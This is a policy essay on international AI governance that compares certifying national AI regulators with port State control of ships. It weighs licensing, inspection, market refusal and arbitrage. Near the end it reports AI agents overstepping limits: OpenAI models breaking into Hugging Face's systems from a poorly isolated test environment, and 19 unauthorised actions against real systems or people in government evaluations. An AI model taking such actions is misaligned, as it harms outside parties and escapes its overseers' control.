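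As one possible standard, they suggest that national regulators license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would have to describe their data and hardware before training began, and data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers. A small State could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, but would impose any penalties itself. The plan leaves out military AI.

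Trager, Kreps and Harack add in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major States could start before there is wide agreement.

### What the plan takes from other industries

The closest precedent is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If American officials find that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, they can bar all its airlines from the United States. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and it examines results as well as laws.

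The plan takes less from shipping than it may seem to. Trager and colleagues write that other countries can detain ships or refuse them entry if the ships' flag State does not comply with IMO standards, but the IMO page they cite is about maritime security. In practice, port States act against particular ships rather than barring all ships under one flag, and the IMO rarely names the States that do badly in its audits. More importantly, the plan's core has no equivalent of the port officer who goes aboard and checks the flag State's work.

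Trager and colleagues find aviation's record encouraging. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and radar must explain much of that fall. Trager and colleagues also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. These figures measure compliance rather than money laundering, and they concede that the extent of laundering is hard to assess.

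### Four possible institutions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, compare four kinds of international body:

| Institution | Task | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help States apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Slow standard-setting, and persuading States to join |
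| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers and computing power together for safety research | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

Only the Governance Organization resembles the plan for certifying countries, and three people worked on both papers. Ho and colleagues' proposal is less definite. They would let monitoring range from self-reporting to inspections of data centres, and they treat import limits as one of several reasons a State might join. Another is access to AI from the Collaborative, which could matter a great deal to a country that sells no AI, because an import ban gives it little reason to join.

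### What has happened since 2023

Governments have not created the organization. Trager and colleagues wanted States to agree on its structure within six months of a global summit, but the summits held since 2023 produced voluntary commitments, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The United Nations decided to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, which are closer to the Commission in the table than to the proposed organization. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

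The United States briefly adopted something like the limits on chips. In January 2025 it sorted countries into three tiers, with easy access for 18 close allies, near-total restrictions for countries under arms embargoes, and caps for everyone else. The tiers reflected political and security ties, not the quality of a country's AI regulation. The next administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

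The plan also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have regulators that could be certified. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described the American regulator as still at the design stage. It predicted that the industry and the administration would settle on something like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

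Other researchers have moved towards more central control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a US-led project among allies could get the most advanced chips first. There is still interest in international rules, however. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

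### The argument from shipping

The case for copying ship inspection depends on six premises:

1. Inspectors can identify the thing they inspect, and it stays much the same between inspections.
2. It has to enter places that other States control.
3. The standard is settled enough to check.
4. An inspector can detect a breach.
5. People close to it gain by reporting a breach.
6. Refusing entry costs the refusing State little.

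Ships don't fully satisfy these premises either. Inspectors often miss false records of rest hours, and many seafarers are afraid to complain. So some form of inspection could be worthwhile for AI even if AI doesn't fully satisfy the premises.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself, though critics often reject such comparisons because the two fields differ so much.

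### Identifying a model

A ship keeps its hull and IMO number for life. A model version can be even easier to identify, because a developer can compute a digital fingerprint of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Changing any of the weights changes the fingerprint. But a finding about the model's behaviour goes out of date quickly, as it does in company audits, because developers keep changing the instructions, filters and tools around the model. Other companies can also build on the model and give it abilities it lacked when inspectors tested it.

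The best reply is to inspect things that change slowly. National regulators do, which is an advantage of certifying countries. So do data centres, since nobody can quietly move thousands of chips. Trager and colleagues suggest a register that gives each specialised chip its own number, and think regulators could verify that a company had trained a model on the hardware it declared. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a system in which cooperating States also recognise one another's cryptographic attestations, signed digital records that can show, for example, which model a computer ran.

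These measures would make hardware and weights about as easy to track as ships, but they would be much less useful for determining how a model behaves after its latest update.

### Ports and internet connections

The *Marit*, the invented bulk carrier, has to dock in Rotterdam to unload, and a Dutch officer can then go aboard. But an AI model can be used in a country without being located there. One data centre can serve customers in a hundred countries, and *Beyond Training* notes that no single regulator can see this cross-border use. A ban on products whose supply chains include uncertified AI would be even harder to enforce. If an engineer uses an uncertified model to design a pump, a customs officer will not be able to tell from the finished pump.

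Companies that sell access need paying customers, and governments can interfere with those sales. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Governments can evidently cut off online access quickly. But this order came from the developer's own government, which resembles a flag State more than a port State. A country whose residents buy access would have to work through local customers, banks and internet providers.

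Models with downloadable weights are the clearest exception to the premise. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and no State can recall every copy. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s, which failed largely because people could copy and share the software.

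Chips have to cross borders physically, so the premise fits them much better. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so chips give a few States a good point of control but are of little use for this purpose to the other 180 or so.

### The power of countries that use AI

Most countries have no frontier developer, just as most port States have few of the world's ships under their own flags. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, call countries with no frontier developer "deployer States" and argue that they can still enforce rules on AI. A hospital or bank that adapts a foreign model is subject to local courts, so the government there can enforce rules against it without help from abroad. Many such businesses are small, and those that obey the rules have a reason to report competitors that don't. Hacker and colleagues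 suggest that deployer States influence developers by forming coalitions in international standards bodies, where each country's organisation usually has one vote.

They concede that enforcing rules against a foreign developer is much harder. A rule for local users is a bit like a rule for the companies that receive a ship's cargo, which can discourage them from using bad ships but doesn't put an officer on board. Standards may also give these States less influence than one would expect from the votes. EU law presumes that a system complies if it meets a "harmonised" European standard, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, is not harmonised.

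So far these countries have made little use of their power. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on what they found, whereas port officers can detain a ship.

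The researcher Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks these countries should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and focus on how people use AI. He argues that the US government will not accept foreign limits on American developers, and that the EU has repeatedly delayed its own rules.

People also disagree about whether one market's rules can improve an AI model everywhere. A ship that needs lifeboats to enter Rotterdam has them for the whole voyage, so port rules protect the crew at sea too. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. The best reply is that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would cost too much. This is persuasive for changes to training, but less so for filters, which a company can switch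 on only in certain countries.

A small country also has less leverage over AI developers than port States usually have over shipowners. A developer that dislikes the country's rules can leave its market and lose very little, whereas a shipowner with cargo for Rotterdam has to go there or lose the business. Deployer States would therefore need to act as a group, as Europe's port States do through the Paris MoU.

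### What an inspector would check

An inspector on the *Marit* can measure a cabin or compare a payslip with a contract. AI has few standards as definite as these. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that this confirms the company has a documented process for managing risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. A certificate for a whole country would be even less direct evidence about individual systems, since it would mainly confirm that a regulator existed and worked properly.

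Trager and colleagues reply that States can begin with the parts they agree on. Even without a complete theory of AI safety, inspectors can check whether a developer registered a large training run, protected the weights against theft and tested whether the model would give instructions for terrorism. Aviation also shows that governments can agree on a framework quickly, since 52 of them negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944. The Maritime Labour Convention, however, drew on more than eighty years of earlier treaties, and AI has no comparable body of treaties to build on.

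Useful thresholds also go out of date. The plan's example of a licensing threshold was 10²⁴ operations in 2023, but the American rule of January 2025 used 10²⁶, a hundred times as many. To choose a threshold well, officials need to know how efficient the best training methods are, information that companies and governments want to keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of letting a few trusted staff see national intelligence, but they don't expect this to fully solve the problem.

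For now, the premise holds for procedures such as registration and security, but not for the question most people care about, whether a model is safe enough to use.

### Finding a breach

An outside government can sometimes test a foreign model quickly. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This is fairly close to a port inspection, except that the institutes had no power to detain what they inspected. Moonshot had promised to release the full weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment.

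The strongest objection is that tests may miss what matters. METR had this doubt about Anthropic's methods, and foreign officials would usually see less than METR did. Tests can provide good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but only weak evidence that it is safe.

Large training runs may be easier to detect because they need so many chips. Ho and colleagues think that automated monitoring might let inspectors examine a run without learning a company's secrets. A developer could split the work among several data centres to stay below the reporting limit, so their operators would need to share records.

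Secrecy creates a larger problem for the certification plan. To keep technical secrets at home, Trager and colleagues want each country's own regulator to inspect its leading companies, which is like leaving ship inspection to the flag State. But port State control exists because flag States couldn't always be trusted to inspect properly, and a government may be tempted to be lenient with a company it considers vital to national power. The plan also allows foreign or international monitoring of companies as an option. This is closer to ship inspection than the core proposal, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that applying one country's rules inside another would be controversial.

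### Who would complain

An AI engineer who reports a skipped safety test has less to gain than a sailor who reports unpaid wages. The sailor wants money he is owed, while the engineer is mostly protecting strangers and may own shares that will lose value if the report becomes public. The engineer may also be just as afraid of losing work.

Business customers are the more promising source of complaints. Hacker and colleagues note that companies using AI want safer models and would like developers to share the liability. A hospital whose software begins to give bad advice after an update has evidence and a financial reason to complain. But customers see only the finished product and can't know about a dangerous result in an internal test, so regulators would still need to hear from developers' staff. An international organization could help by accepting confidential reports from any country,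 much as the ILO lets unions contradict their own governments.

### The price of refusing entry

When Australia banned the *Wooyang Venus*, Australian exporters could load their cargo onto another ship. A country that refused a leading AI model might have few substitutes. After the American order of June 2026, businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their work had to stop mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a country that gives it up may be easier to attack. A country that depends on American models must also worry that the United States will cut it off first.

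Certifying whole countries makes it harder for members to refuse uncertified AI. If the organization withdrew America's certificate, members would have to give up most of the leading closed models at once, along with products made with them. American companies would know that members were very reluctant to do this. The threat would be much more credible against a country with a small AI industry, so the plan could end up being stricter with weak countries than with strong ones.

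The best reply is that States would share the burden of refusing a model and could keep refusals narrow. If twenty countries suspended one version of a model until its developer fixed a fault, each could switch to the previous version or a competitor's model, while the developer would lose twenty markets. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) makes the related point that certification matters in other industries because market and policy conditions give it force, not because of the label itself.

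Trade law also favours narrow refusals. A State defending a trade restriction at the World Trade Organization may have to show that no less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that their controls would probably pass if the controls reduced the risk and followed agreed standards. But suspending one dangerous model usually restricts trade less than shutting out a whole country, so a country-wide ban would be easier to defend if the country's regulator had failed.

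### Moving to a lenient country

If some countries regulate AI strictly, companies may move their work to others. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares this to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. Companies also use this possibility to argue against regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the argument, OpenAI has warned that such "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight.

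Moving frontier training to another country is harder than changing a ship's flag, which is mostly paperwork, because training requires chips, electricity and skilled staff that few countries have in sufficient quantity. A company could more easily move part of its work, such as testing or hosting a model, to a foreign subsidiary. The number of countries where a company could train models may also grow. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $1 million in four years.

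Companies have less reason to relocate when rules apply wherever they sell. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some people see provisions of the EU's AI Act as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by moving. Port inspections have a similar effect on ships.

Certification could, however, create a new kind of arbitrage, in which companies look for the most lenient certified country and customers abroad have to accept the result. Mutual recognition carries the same risk. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending existing accreditation networks to AI so that countries can rely on each other's certificates, and Marwala proposes "governance passports", auditable records of how developers trained and tested a model. Both would save companies from repeating checks in every market. But buying countries should keep the right to check whether a certificate is accurate,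 as port States do when they have clear grounds to doubt it.

### A model in three countries

Suppose a company trains an AI model in the United States, runs it in a data centre in Malaysia and sells access to hospitals in Brazil. The United States is like the flag State, while Malaysia and Brazil split the functions of the port State. Malaysia could order the data centre's operator to switch the model off, though few Malaysians may use it. Brazil has the best reason to act, because the patients are there, but it has no physical control over the model.

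Suppose first that the United States and Malaysia both have certificates under the certification plan. Brazil admits Heron without testing it. Six months later the company updates the model, and it starts recommending dangerous doses of a common drug. Brazil can stop its own hospitals from using Heron and can complain to the American regulator. If the regulator does nothing, the organization's main sanction is to withdraw the American certificate, which is far out of proportion to one bad update.

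If the United States has no certificate, Brazil must bar every model trained there, including Heron, even if Heron is the safest medical model available. If the company then publishes the weights, a Brazilian hospital can download Heron and run it on its own computers. Brazilian inspectors can visit the hospital, but they will have even less power over the developer.

A system closer to port State control would deal with the faulty update better. Brazil would accept American approval as prima facie evidence but could test any version of Heron when it had clear grounds, such as a hospital's complaint. If a version failed, Brazil would suspend it and notify the other members. Malaysia would then have to stop its data centre from supplying that version to member countries until the developer corrected it. Malaysia would be acting on another State's finding, which the regional agreements on port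 inspection don't require for ships. But this would burden each member far less than a ban on American AI.

### Harm before any sale

Controls on market access can't undo harm a model causes before anyone buys it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated. Inspectors' own tests can go wrong too. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

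Woodward and Rogoyski blame the Hugging Face attack on human failures, particularly poor isolation of the test environment. They argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how they deploy and contain them. Port inspection has a similar problem, because a ship can sink before an officer in port inspects it. The law of the sea therefore requires the flag State to have a surveyor examine a ship before registering it.

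The nearest equivalent for AI is a licence before training, which the certification plan includes. The threat of losing foreign markets could give a government a reason to supervise its laboratories from the start. That threat would be weaker if a company used its most capable model only for its own research, since customs officers would have no product to stop. It would also do little to persuade a government that valued the model for military reasons. Withholding chips takes effect earlier than an import ban, but it doesn't affect chips that a company already has.

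Preventing this kind of harm therefore depends mainly on the countries where companies build frontier models, above all the United States and China. Each would have to admit the other's inspectors or trust the other's regulator. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. Hatz describes research concluding that, after the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily see an inspection system designed by the United States the same way, especially if it came with limits on chips.
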